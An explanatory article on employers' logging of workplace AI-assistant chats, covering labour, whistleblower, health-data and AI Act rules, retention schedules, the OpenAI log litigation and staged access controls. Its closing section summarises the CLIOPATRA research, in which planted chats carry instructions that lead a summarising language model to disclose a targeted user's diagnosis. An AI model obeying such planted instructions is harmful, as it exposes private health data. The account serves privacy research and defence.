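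The activity must also be "concerted", meaning that the worker acts with others or tries to start group action. A leaflet easily meets this test. Privately asking the assistant whether one's own salary is fair may not, unless the question is a step towards discussing pay with colleagues. Even then, an employer may break the law by punishing a worker to prevent such discussions. In *Parexel International* (2011), the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act, found that an employer had unlawfully dismissed a worker for this reason, although she had not yet discussed pay with colleagues.

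An employer may generally watch union activity done openly in front of it, but it may not go out of its way to spy. The firm can therefore keep a log that covers everyone and was set up for security reasons before the campaign. It would probably break the law if it switched on logging because it had heard about the leaflet, or if it searched existing chats for "union" or the names of suspected organisers.

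An employer can also break the law by creating the impression of surveillance, even if it has read nothing. The NLRB asks whether a worker would reasonably assume from the employer's words or actions that it was watching their union activities. A manager who tells the New York worker "I hear you're good at leaflets" may well create that impression, because the worker had shown the draft only to the assistant.

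Clear notice helps the employer here. In *Stern Produce* (2024), a driver covered the camera in a truck's cab during a break, and a supervisor texted the driver to uncover it. The NLRB found that the text created an impression of surveillance. A federal appeals court disagreed, partly because company rules already required drivers to leave the cameras on. An employer could similarly argue that a worker who signed a notice about recorded chats should not be surprised when someone mentions a recording. That argument would be much weaker if the notice promised that managers cannot browse chats, as the invented firm's does.

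The firm may also restrict the assistant to work tasks. In *Caesars Entertainment* (2019), the NLRB held that employers can generally keep their IT systems for business use, even when workers want to use them to organise. According to Law360's *NLRB Backs Tesla In Workplace Tech Rule Row*, the agency applied a 2019 ruling when it upheld Tesla's restrictions on using its technology at a New York plant where workers were organising. But the firm must apply such a rule equally. If it lets people plan holidays with the assistant but disciplines the author of the leaflet, the NLRB is likely to treat the discipline as an attack on the union.

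If the worker were in Milan, the firm would have even less freedom. Article 8 of Italy's Workers' Statute forbids employers to investigate workers' political, religious or union opinions, or any facts irrelevant to their professional aptitude. Searching the log for union supporters would break this rule even if union representatives had agreed to the log itself.

### Workplace rules after *Stericycle*

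An AI policy's wording can break American labour law even if the policy is never enforced. Under *Stericycle*, a 2023 decision, a rule may be illegal if workers could reasonably read it as discouraging them from using their labour rights. According to SHRM, a human resources association, such a rule can still be legal if the employer has a strong business reason and could not have worded it more narrowly.

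A rule such as "Do not enter negative statements about the company into AI tools" would probably not survive a legal challenge, because a worker could take it to cover complaints about pay. "Do not enter passwords or client files" should be acceptable. The National Law Review's *The AI Knows Too Much* (2026) warns that employers could also face challenges to a blanket ban on AI tools or a confidentiality rule covering everything the tools produce.

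The invented firm's notice says that it does not limit workers' right to discuss pay. This disclaimer is useful, but the law firm Fisher Phillips advises employers that such disclaimers do not fix vague or overbroad language. The invented firm should write each rule narrowly instead of relying on a disclaimer at the end to correct them all.

*Stericycle* may soon be overturned. The NLRB's general counsel, Crystal Carey, who decides which cases to prosecute, is asking the agency to overturn it in a case against Honeywell. In an August 2026 memo, she told regional offices to keep applying existing law in the meantime. The NLRB traditionally overturns precedent only with three votes. Brightmine's *Additional NLRB Member Opens Door to Reverse Union-Friendly Decisions* reports that a new member joined the agency's two Republicans on August 17, and it lists *Stericycle* among the decisions at risk.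 Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* reports that the new majority's first reversal, in September, concerned discipline for workers' outbursts. An employer writing a policy now should still follow *Stericycle*, and a narrow rule would remain lawful even if the law changed.

The NLRB's most direct attempt to deal with digital monitoring was memo GC 23-02, issued in October 2022 by Jennifer Abruzzo, then general counsel. She wanted the NLRB to presume a violation if an employer's monitoring, taken as a whole, would tend to keep a reasonable worker from protected activity. HR Policy Association's *NLRB Q3 2023 Report* (2023) describes critics' fear that employers could use keystroke software to spot words such as "union". William Cowen, the acting general counsel, withdrew the memo on February 14, 2025.

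The memo had only set out what prosecutors would argue, and the NLRB never adopted its presumption. The older bans on spying on workers and on giving them the impression that they are being spied on remain. Workers have lost an argument that might have let them challenge a very broad log without first proving that the employer aimed it at a union.

### A question about reporting fraud

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who learn through work about breaches of EU law in areas such as public procurement, product safety, competition and data protection, and report them. Many countries have extended this protection to people who report breaches of national law. Companies with at least 50 workers must set up a confidential reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months.

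Only staff authorised to handle reports may learn who made one, unless the reporter explicitly consents or the law requires disclosure in an official investigation or court case. The same protection covers any information that would let someone identify the reporter. The directive also bans retaliation, from dismissal to a bad reference. If a reporter shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it acted for another reason.

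The Milan worker's question probably doesn't trigger most of this protection. The directive defines an internal report as communicating information about a breach within the organisation, and a worker who asks how to report something has not yet told anyone. Even if the prompt described the invoices in detail, the worker sent it to a drafting tool, not to the people who receive reports. A lawyer could argue that the words reached the employer when its system stored them, but relying on that argument would be a considerable risk for the worker.

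Gehrmann and colleagues note that companies already use AI to process whistleblowers' reports. An employee could therefore easily mistake telling the company's AI about wrongdoing for telling the company.

In the British case *Bolton School v Evans* (2006), a teacher broke into a school's computer system to prove that it was insecure, then told the school. The Court of Appeal held that whistleblowing law protected the teacher's disclosure but not the investigation before it. Typing a question is far more innocent than hacking, but a worker who does so before making a report faces a similar gap in protection. The directive partly fills this gap by requiring penalties for anyone who hinders or tries to hinder a report. If a Milan manager saw the prompt and moved the worker off the supplier's account, the worker could complain of obstruction but might not benefit from the reversed burden of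 proof.

Once the worker files a report, the draft in the log can identify them. Even if the reporting team keeps the worker's name secret, an investigator who searches chats for the supplier's name may find the whole report under the worker's account. The firm may investigate the suspected fraud, and may have to, but it should not search the log to find out who complained. In 2018, British regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter. Staley had to ask the bank's security staff for help. If the bank had kept a searchable chat log, he might have been able to find the author by searching for a few words from the letter.

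### An illness and its diagnosis

German employers usually learn that a worker is ill and for how long, but the sick note does not include the diagnosis. The Munich worker's prompt may reveal it. The firm would have no good reason to search for the diagnosis, and it could not use the illness against the worker in a promotion decision. If it has to decide whether to adjust the job, it should ask the worker or an occupational doctor for the facts it needs.

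An employer's knowledge can also create duties. Under Britain's Equality Act, an employer generally has to make reasonable adjustments only if it knows, or should know, that a worker is disabled. If a London firm stored a worker's prompt about multiple sclerosis, the worker could argue that the firm should have known about the disability. A tribunal might reject that argument if nobody had read the chat, but the firm would be in a stronger position if it had never kept the chat.

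American law gives the same prompt much less protection. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, covers healthcare providers and health insurers but not the employment records an employer holds. The Americans with Disabilities Act limits the medical questions employers can ask and requires them to keep the answers confidential. In *EEOC v. Thrivent Financial* (2012), however, an appeals court held that this duty did not cover a worker's migraines, because the worker had volunteered the information after a manager asked about an absence. An employer could probably make the same argument about an illness that a worker mentions to an assistant.

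Family medical history has stronger protection. The federal Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act bars employers from requesting genetic information, which includes relatives' illnesses. Its regulations count searching a person's belongings for such information as a request. An employer might be excused for coming across "my mother and aunt both had breast cancer" by accident, but not for searching chats for hereditary diseases.

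### A claim against the employer

The London worker is protected even before filing anything. The Equality Act bans an employer from treating someone badly because it believes they may bring a discrimination claim. If a manager read the prompt and cancelled the worker's training, the worker could sue for victimisation as well as discrimination.

A worker using the assistant to prepare a claim for unpaid holiday would have less protection. British law makes it automatically unfair to dismiss someone for asserting certain statutory rights, but only if the worker has already started proceedings or told the employer that it broke the law. As with whistleblowing, a draft written in the assistant may come too early to be protected.

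The firm may preserve relevant records once it expects a claim, and Article 9's exception for legal claims allows it to process sensitive data when that is necessary for its defence. It may search for emails about who got the promotion and why, but its defence does not justify reading a chat in which the worker assesses their own weak points. Legal privilege might not protect such a chat, since in February 2026 a federal court in New York refused it for documents that a party had prepared with Claude.

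### Bans on reading emotions and predicting strikes

Most of these rules require weighing the employer's reasons. EU law bans some practices regardless of those reasons, but the bans are narrower than their wording suggests.

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

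Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban on inferring workers' emotions covers only systems that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice. CMS lists software that infers emotions from written text among the examples outside the ban. An employer's meeting assistant therefore may not infer anger from a worker's voice, but a second program could look for anger in the transcript of the same meeting. Freshfields reports that keystroke patterns also count as biometric data, so a program may not infer stress from how a worker types, although the ban does not cover inferring stress from the words.

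The guidelines do not bind courts, and Article 5(1)(f) does not mention biometric data, so a judge could read the ban more widely. But an employer's lawyers would point out that the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system does mention biometric data. For now, workers who want to stop an employer from scoring the mood of their prompts have a better case under the GDPR. A program that looked for signs of burnout would be inferring information about health, which falls under Article 9 of the GDPR.

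The Platform Work Directive bans more practices but protects fewer people. It covers people who work through digital platforms, such as food delivery and ride-hailing apps, whether they are employees or self-employed. Article 7 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) bars platforms from using automated systems to process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations. Platforms also may not use these systems to predict whether someone will exercise a fundamental right, such as joining a union or taking collective action, or to infer union membership or health.

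Suppose a delivery company gives its couriers a support chatbot. It is unclear whether a courier's chat with it counts as a "private conversation", because the directive's examples are exchanges with other platform workers and workers' representatives. Either way, the company could not use the chats to predict a strike. But Article 7 applies only to automated systems, so if a manager read the chats one by one, the couriers would have to rely on the GDPR.

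EU countries had to put the directive into national law by December 2, 2026. *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026) reported that all the others missed it. The day before, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) had named three of the four, Italy, Slovakia and Estonia, and the fourth appears to be Lithuania. A courier in Milan can therefore rely on national law, but one in Munich has to wait for a German law, because an EU directive does not by itself create duties for a private company.

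The invented firm is not a platform, so Article 7 does not bind it anywhere. The European Parliament wants rules on algorithmic management that would extend similar bans to ordinary employers, but no such law exists yet.

### Why a union filter makes a list of union supporters

Software that filters chats about unions out of the log, so that an employer can respect these limits, has to read each prompt and sort workers' messages by the subject the employer is trying not to know about. If it marks a chat "union: do not store", the mark suggests which worker is organising.

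Suppose one in 2,000 of the firm's 100,000 daily prompts concerns a union, which makes 50 a day. A filter that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest would flag 45 prompts correctly and about 100 wrongly each day. More than two-thirds of the flags would be wrong, and five prompts about unions would still be in the log. Some of the wrongly flagged prompts would come from personnel staff who were only drafting a letter to the works council.

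The filter would probably process special-category data under Article 9, even though it is meant to protect workers. A delivery platform might break Article 7 by using it. In Britain, a list of union activists is an illegal blacklist if an employer compiles it to discriminate. In New York, workers who learned that software was looking for union talk could reasonably believe the firm was watching them.

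Deleting the marks helps only partly. If the audit log shows that a worker sent ten prompts and the store contains nine, the mismatch suggests that the missing prompt was sensitive. Filtering out union, health and legal chats under a single unnamed category would make it harder to tell what the prompt was about, but a manager who already suspected the worker of organising might still infer that it concerned a union.

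### Comparing the remedies

Employers have several ways to protect these conversations that do not require software to recognise them.

| Remedy | What it protects | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A private mode that stores nothing | Any subject the worker chooses | Workers forget to use it, and a record of who did can arouse suspicion |
| Search terms that nobody may use | Chats that someone would otherwise look up under "union" or "cancer" | A search for a colleague's name can still turn up the leaflet |
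| Separate channels | Fraud reports and medical questions that go straight to people with a duty of secrecy | The draft stays in the log if the worker wrote it with the assistant first |
| Immediate deletion of all chats | Every subject, without sorting | The firm loses evidence of attacks, and a legal hold overrides it |

Banning search terms is the easiest remedy to set up but the weakest. The firm would need lists in English, German and Italian, and these would miss workers who write "the thing on Thursday" but block legitimate searches for "works council agreement". Banning searches made for certain purposes, such as finding out who supports a union, covers more but works only if someone checks the searches.

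A private mode works better if everyone has access to it and the firm encourages people to use it for ordinary tasks. If only organisers and sick people switch it on, using it suggests that someone is organising or sick. The firm can still check private chats for passwords as they pass through, as long as it stores nothing when there is no match. It also has to find out what the vendor keeps, because the vendor may hold a copy for a time even when chats are hidden from the employer.

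A simpler solution for the password plan is to check each prompt in memory and store only the suspicious string. The firm then keeps the leaflet, the diagnosis and the discrimination claim out of its log, and it doesn't have to decide which prompts are sensitive. But it also can't look back through three days of chats after an attack.

The firm still needs the reporting channel, because the law requires it and the Milan worker needs someone to act on the fraud. The firm can set up the assistant to answer such questions with the channel's address and a warning that the chat is not a report. The model has to read the question anyway to answer it, and the firm does not need to record that anyone asked.

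## Setting how long chats are kept

In its New York notice, the invented firm promises to delete chats after three days and metadata after six months. Before it commits to these periods, it has to check them against laws that require deleting records and laws that require keeping them.

The retention period determines how much text there is to read, steal or hand to a court. If workers send 100,000 prompts every day, including weekends, three days of storage holds 300,000 prompts, 30 days holds 3 million and a year holds 36.5 million. If they send prompts only on working days, as in the firm's total of 25 million a year, 30 days holds about 2 million.

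### The duty to delete

The GDPR's storage limitation principle, in Article 5(1)(e), allows an organisation to keep personal data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose of processing requires. The GDPR gives no number of days, so the employer has to work one out. This is fairly easy for a purpose such as finding leaked passwords, because the security team can estimate how long an investigation takes. An employer can't work out a period for "business purposes", because they have no end point.

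The purpose for keeping data can also end without anyone noticing. In *Digi* (2022), a Hungarian internet provider copied customers' details into a test database while repairing a fault, then forgot about the copy. Almost a year and a half later, an ethical hacker got into the database, which contained details of about 322,000 people. The EU Court of Justice ruled that the company could not keep the copy longer than its tests and repairs required, even though it had collected the original data lawfully. An employer that exports chats for one investigation and leaves the file on a shared drive afterwards has the same problem.

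The New York office has no general duty of this kind. The SHIELD Act, a state data security law, requires businesses to dispose of certain private information within a reasonable time once they no longer need it. It covers items such as social security numbers and log-in details, so it would apply to some leaked passwords but not to a worker's draft complaint.

### Italy's 21 days and the Lombardy decision

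Regulators have set time limits for keeping other workplace records. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, first proposed seven days for the email metadata that employers need to run a mail system, then settled on 21 days as the normal limit without a union agreement. An employer without such an agreement can keep the metadata longer if it shows that its own technical circumstances require it.

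The regional government of Lombardy had no union agreement when the Garante inspected it. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 29 aprile 2025* (2025), the region used Microsoft 365 and for 90 days kept records of who emailed whom, when and under what subject line. The region argued that email was a work tool and so was exempt. The Garante replied that the mail system created these records automatically, whatever the worker did, and that the employer still had them after the worker deleted the message. The employer could therefore use them to monitor staff indirectly.

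The region also said that Microsoft's licence fixed the retention period at 90 days and that the region's administrators could not shorten it. The Garante still fined the region for the time before it reached agreements with its unions, but did not order a shorter period for email after that.

The region kept its staff's browsing logs for 365 days, and an agreement was not enough to justify them. The logs listed the websites that staff visited and the blocked ones they tried to open. The region reasonably argued that it needed the long period because some attackers stay hidden in a network for months or even years. It had also divided the data among three contractors. One knew the computer's network address, another knew which computer used that address, and the third knew whose computer it was.

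Garante Privacy credited the region with this precaution but noted that the region could still combine the three pieces. It ordered the region to cut the retention period to 90 days and to keep older logs only in anonymous form. The region must also anonymise the failed attempts. When an alarm goes off, it must normally examine a whole department's traffic before looking at one person's computer.

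The region's helpdesk records are probably the closest of the three to chats, because they contain workers' requests for help. Some dated from 2016. The region had planned to keep requests in its new helpdesk system for 78 months but reduced this to 12 during the investigation, and the Garante accepted the shorter period. Twelve months may still be too long for chats, because the region wanted old requests to help technicians deal with recurring faults, whereas a question to an assistant usually isn't needed once it has been answered.

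DLA Piper's *The Garante issues first GDPR fine over employees' email metadata privacy breach* (2025) breaks the €50,000 fine down into €20,000 for the email metadata, €25,000 for the browsing logs and €5,000 for the helpdesk records. The law firm expects that a private company would have paid considerably more.

### France's six to twelve months

The French data protection authority, the CNIL, recommends a longer period for a different kind of record, security logs that show who created, opened, changed or deleted personal data in a system. Its *Délibération no 2021-122 du 14 octobre 2021* (2021) advises organisations to keep these logs for six months to a year. The CNIL considers this usually long enough to identify a security breach, without building up a mass of data that attackers could steal or the organisation could use for another purpose.

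An organisation can sometimes justify a retention period of up to three years if its own staff are likely to misuse the data and it regularly checks for this. For example, a hospital might want to catch employees looking up their neighbours' records. But CNIL does not accept the time limit for prosecuting such misuse as a sufficient reason on its own, although lawyers often base retention periods on the longest time in which somebody could bring a case.

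The recommendation is not binding, and it does not cover systems whose main purpose is the logging itself.

### How far these figures apply to chats

Neither regulator was writing about AI assistants, but the French figure fits the record of who has opened the chat log, which the firm needs to catch an investigator who reads chats out of curiosity. It also fits an agent's action record fairly well, as long as that record lists the files the agent opened but leaves out their contents.

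CNIL's guidance does not support keeping the text of chats for a year, because it advises against copying the underlying data into a log. If an organisation deletes that data within six months, the log should not preserve it for longer. The invented firm's plan has a problem because it would delete a clinic letter after three days but keep its file name, such as "oncology appointment", in the audit log for six months. The firm should replace file names with codes when it deletes the files.

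The Italian figures are a better guide for chat metadata than for the text of chats. If an employer can monitor workers through senders and subject lines, it can also do so through times and file names. The text reveals far more, so the figures give only an upper limit on how long to keep it.

### The AI Act's six-month minimum

The EU's AI Act sets a minimum retention period instead of a maximum. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, so that people can trace faults and risks. Under Article 19, providers, which develop these systems or market them under their own name, must keep the logs for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26(6) places the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the systems (European Commission, *Article 26*). Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's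 control.

Both articles allow exceptions where EU or national law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. The scope of this exception is unclear. The GDPR requires deletion once the data's purpose has ended but does not set a period, so a firm that deleted a high-risk system's logs after a month would have to argue that this general principle overrides the articles' specific minimum retention period.

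The firm can largely avoid the conflict by keeping a log that leaves out the text of the chats. Article 12 requires a record of events, but for most systems it does not list what each entry must contain. It may well be enough for an entry to show that the system scored a job application at 10:42, which version it used, and who checked the result.

An ordinary assistant that drafts text or summarises contracts is usually outside these rules, because the high-risk category depends on what a system is for. In employment, the category includes systems for recruitment, promotion, dismissal and monitoring performance. If the firm's personnel department set up its general assistant to rank job applicants, that use would be high-risk, and the firm could even become the system's provider in law, responsible for its design as well as its logs. Narrow tasks such as converting CVs to a standard layout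 may be exempt, provided that the system does not profile anyone. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on which uses count as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

None of these logging duties applies yet. Their start has been postponed to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, according to the National Law Review. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. An employer that cites the AI Act today as its reason for keeping six months of chats is therefore wrong, because the duties have not started and, in most cases, do not cover the system it uses.

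### Rules that require records

Financial regulation can require much longer periods. Under Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), brokers must keep communications relating to their business for at least three years. EU investment firms must keep electronic communications about client orders for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks. In December 2021, JPMorgan's securities business agreed to pay the SEC $125 million for failing to preserve WhatsApp and personal text messages in which staff had discussed business.

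Suppose a broker in New York asks an AI assistant for three versions of an email to a client and sends one. The employer must keep the sent email. It is less clear whether the employer must also keep the prompt and the two rejected drafts, because the broker didn't send them. If the assistant answers clients directly, its answers are much more clearly business communications. A cautious employer might keep everything, but it should do so only for staff whose work the rule covers.

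Firms outside finance have similar duties on a smaller scale. American anti-discrimination regulations require private employers with at least 15 workers to keep personnel records, including those about promotions, for a year. If a New York manager uses the assistant to compare two candidates for promotion, the chat could be such a record, and the firm would then break the rule by deleting it after three days. The manager can avoid this by saving the comparison in the personnel file and letting the chat expire.

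Public bodies have less freedom to delete chats, and outsiders may be entitled to see what they keep. In March 2025, *New Scientist* published ChatGPT conversations it had obtained under Britain's Freedom of Information Act from the department of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. Kyle had asked ChatGPT why British businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. The department had refused an earlier request that included personal use, and released only the chats Kyle had written in an official capacity.

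Later that year, journalists in Washington State used public records requests to obtain thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from the cities of Everett and Bellingham. Staff there had used ChatGPT to draft policy documents and emails to residents.

In Britain, it is a crime to delete a record to prevent its release after somebody has asked for it. American archive rules generally base how long a record must be kept on its content, so a prompt about a planning decision may have to be kept as long as the other papers on that decision. A city that deletes all its chats after three days could therefore break the law, even though a data protection lawyer would recommend the same policy to a private firm.

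### When a lawsuit stops deletion

In US federal courts, a party that can foresee litigation must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records. If it loses them, the judge may try to repair the damage to the other side. Judges reserve the harshest measures, such as telling jurors to presume that the lost records were unfavourable, for parties that intended to deprive the other side of evidence.

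The invented firm is therefore fairly safe if it routinely deleted a chat before anyone had reason to expect a claim. But if a worker's lawyer writes about a claim on Monday and the software is still deleting the manager's chats on Tuesday, the firm is in legal trouble. Because it keeps chats for only three days, it has very little time to stop the deletions.

A legal hold should cover only the people and subjects in dispute. If a worker says the firm denied them a promotion because of racism, the firm needs the chats of the managers who made the decision, not those of all 5,000 workers. The firm also needs to review its holds regularly, because a hold that nobody lifts amounts to permanent storage. For chats in Munich or Milan, a hold for an American lawsuit would probably have to rest on legitimate interests, which is another reason to keep it narrow.

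### The OpenAI litigation

A lawsuit against a vendor can also affect its customers, as the copyright cases against OpenAI show. The New York Times sued in December 2023, and other publishers followed. The plaintiffs want to find out how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. On May 13, 2025, Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs "that would otherwise be deleted" from then on.

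OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order suspended this for the free and paid personal plans, for the Team plan used by smaller businesses, and for outside software connected to its models, unless the customer had an agreement that OpenAI would store nothing. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. If a small company on the Team plan had told its workers in April that deleted chats would be gone within a month, that would no longer have been true by June.

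OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on September 26, 2025, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to almost 90 website domains that the publishers had named, wherever the users were.

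In a separate dispute, the publishers asked for 120 million user chats, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work. Judge Wang ordered the company to produce all 20 million, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

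The judges found that even chats that reproduced no articles were relevant, because they could support OpenAI's fair use defence. They also found that users had enough protection from the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting how the parties could use the material. Judge Stein rejected a comparison with secret wiretaps because users had given their chats to OpenAI voluntarily. That reasoning applies less well to workers whose employers require them to use an assistant.

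OpenAI had kept these 20 million chats on its own, not because of the preservation order. They dated from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded business customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). A company that deletes chats early has fewer to hand over if a court orders it to.

Removing the identifying details was also difficult. OpenAI's first version contained more than 19 billion redactions, or roughly a thousand per chat, and Judge Wang called it unusable. In March 2026 the judge ordered the company to produce another 88 million logs, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports.

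In their July 2026 motion for sanctions, the publishers allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They say OpenAI had to replace more than a million chats in the agreed sample because the originals disappeared before it could produce them. An employer could make the same mistake on a smaller scale if its lawyers announced a hold but nobody told the administrator who runs the deletion software.

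Before signing with a vendor, the invented firm should ask what would happen to its chats if someone sued the vendor. Data Privacy and Security Insider recommends covering this in the contract, along with what the vendor keeps and for how long. A contract cannot override a court order, but it can require the vendor to tell the firm about one, so the firm can correct its notice to workers.

### A schedule for the invented firm

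Employers can best reconcile these duties by setting a separate retention period for each type of record. CNIL's *Référentiel durées de conservation gestion des ressources humaines* (2026) does this for personnel files. It lists each record, when its period starts and ends, and whether the period is a legal obligation or a recommendation. For example, employers must keep entries in the French staff register for five years after a worker leaves.

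The invented firm's schedule might look like this.

| Record | Period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Text of chats, attached files and text that agents copied from files | 3 days | To check where else a leaked password went |
| Password alerts | Until the worker changes the password, or 30 days at most | To confirm the change |
| Metadata with workers' names | 90 days in Munich, Milan and London, 6 months in New York | To trace attacks that emerge slowly |
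| Agents' action records, without file contents | 6 months | To trace mistakes, such as a wrong payment, that surface late |
| Record of who opened chats | 1 year | To catch misuse of the log |
| Communications and personnel records that a specific law covers | The legal period, in a separate archive | To comply with that law |
| Records under a legal hold | Until the dispute ends | To preserve evidence |
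| Usage counts for large teams, without names | No fixed limit | They do not identify anyone |

The Milan office would need a union agreement for most of these periods. Without one, it should keep only the metadata it needs to run and protect the assistant, for no more than 21 days. The 90-day period comes from Lombardy and is a cautious choice for London and Munich, where no regulator has set an equivalent figure.

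Three days may be too short. If a worker pasted a password on the Friday evening before a public holiday, the chat would be deleted before the security team returned on Tuesday. The firm could keep chats for five days instead, as long as it corrected its notice. It would then hold up to 500,000 prompts at a time. If one prompt in a thousand revealed something sensitive, up to 500 would be sensitive, compared with 25,000 in a year's archive.

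The firm also has to make sure that nobody uses the separate archive to get around the schedule. Each record in it should have an end date and a named law that requires keeping it. Otherwise, a department that wants to keep chats longer can easily move everything there "for compliance".

### Where deletion goes wrong

Most retention failures involve a forgotten copy. With AI assistants, this is probably most often the searchable copy kept for compliance. A handbook that tells workers "you can delete your chats at any time" is misleading if that copy remains after they delete a chat.

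Backups can last far longer than the originals. In Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 12 marzo 2026 n. 165* (2026), an employer said it disabled departing workers' mailboxes for 14 days and then deleted them from its live systems, but kept them in its backups for five years. The invented firm would break its own three-day promise if its ordinary backups included the hidden mailbox folder. It should either exclude that folder or overwrite the backups quickly.

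The software may also delete chats later than its settings suggest. Microsoft's clean-up programs run every few days, so a chat with a three-day limit can stay in the hidden folder for a week or more. If two retention rules cover the same chat, Microsoft's system generally follows the longer one. A longer rule an administrator set up years ago for another purpose can therefore override the new schedule without warning.

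Employers also forget old systems when they change suppliers. When Lombardy replaced its helpdesk software, the old database stayed in use for a time, but the region's data protection contract with the new suppliers did not cover it. An employer that moves from Copilot to Claude could leave a year of chats in Microsoft's system, with nobody responsible for deleting them.

The firm can easily test its retention schedule before staff start using the assistant. An administrator types a made-up phrase into a chat, attaches a file with a made-up name, and waits for the retention period to end, then searches for both in the mailbox, the file store, the audit log, the backups and any exports. If either turns up where it should not, the firm has to fix the settings or change the notice.

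## Deciding who may read a chat and when

The invented firm keeps each chat for three days. During that time its security team could read any chat, but it rarely needs to. The team can answer most questions about how people use the assistant with counts, and most of the rest by reading only a sentence or two. The firm can therefore review chats in stages, moving to a more intrusive stage only if the previous one leaves a question unanswered. This also helps it pass the legal balancing test.

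No statute prescribes the following stages, but they would suit the firm's European offices and do no harm in New York.

| Stage | What starts it | Who approves it | What the firm records | When the worker learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group statistics | A planned report on a set question | Senior management, with the works council in Munich | The question, the group sizes and who received the report | In the general notice |
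| Automated checks | Every new prompt | The head of security, with the works council in Munich, for each new rule | The rule, its date and the number of flags | In the general notice |
| Pseudonymised extract | A flag that survives two automated checks | Nobody case by case, because the approved rule sets the limits | Who read the extract and what they decided | Through published totals, unless the firm goes on to identify the worker |
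| Identification | A written reason why the firm cannot act without the name | A compliance officer outside the worker's department | The reason, the approver and the time | Within a day, unless the officer records why telling the worker must wait |
| Full chat | A question that the extract and the worker's own explanation leave open | The compliance officer and an in-house lawyer | Which chats they opened and any copies they made | Before anyone opens it, with the same exception |

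An analyst who sees a threat to someone's life should be able to read the chat without waiting for the compliance officer's approval, and record the reason afterwards. The firm also has to act quickly, because the chat will be gone if the officer takes four days to answer. While the analyst waits, the firm can copy only the flagged chat into a case file, then delete the copy if the officer refuses.

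### Group statistics and minimum group sizes

If a report shows that one person in a team of six asked about parental leave, the team's manager can probably guess who it was. The usual protection is a minimum group size. The firm might report only on groups of at least 20 people, and only on topics that at least 20 people raised. It should count people instead of chats, because one worker can write 20 prompts about the same problem.

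A reader can sometimes work out a number the firm left out. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of 100 conversations: if 70% show low frustration and 29% medium, the remaining one must show high frustration. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy harm unless it exposes an identifiable person or organisation. Such exposure is more likely in an office, where the manager knows who is in the group. If a department of 21 loses one worker and a topic disappears from the next report, the manager may guess whose topic it was. Rounding the figures and merging rare categories would make such guesses harder.

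Reporting on a large group does not hide what is true of everyone in it. If all 20 lawyers in Milan ask about redundancy pay, the report reveals that each of them asked.

### Summaries without readers

Counts work only if somebody has chosen the categories in advance. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to find categories in the chats themselves. A language model summarises each chat, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few chats or too few accounts. A model writes a title and a short description for each remaining group, and a final check removes descriptions that still contain private information. An analyst can then see that many people draft complaint letters without seeing the letters themselves.

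Clio recovered the correct categories with 94% accuracy in a test on 19,476 artificial chats. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, no group description containing private information reached the analyst. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49, so the invented firm could afford a similar system.

These protections depend on language models following instructions, which an attacker can exploit. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz tested this in *CLIOPATRA* (2026), using a local copy of Clio and invented medical chats. Their attacker knew the targeted user's age, gender and at least one symptom. To learn the diagnosis, the attacker planted fake chats that resembled the user's and contained instructions to reveal the illness in the group's description.

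With 1,000 chats in the system, the attack extracted the diagnosis in up to 65% of cases, depending on the models, and was almost always right when it gave an answer. Larger collections were safer. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the success rate fell from 26% at 1,000 chats to 2% at 100,000.

Anthropic had specialists at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users from summaries it was about to publish. They identified nobody, but linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic considers planted chats impractical because an attacker would not know when Anthropic would take its sample, and the planted chats would have to be randomly selected from a huge volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit does not rule out their attack.

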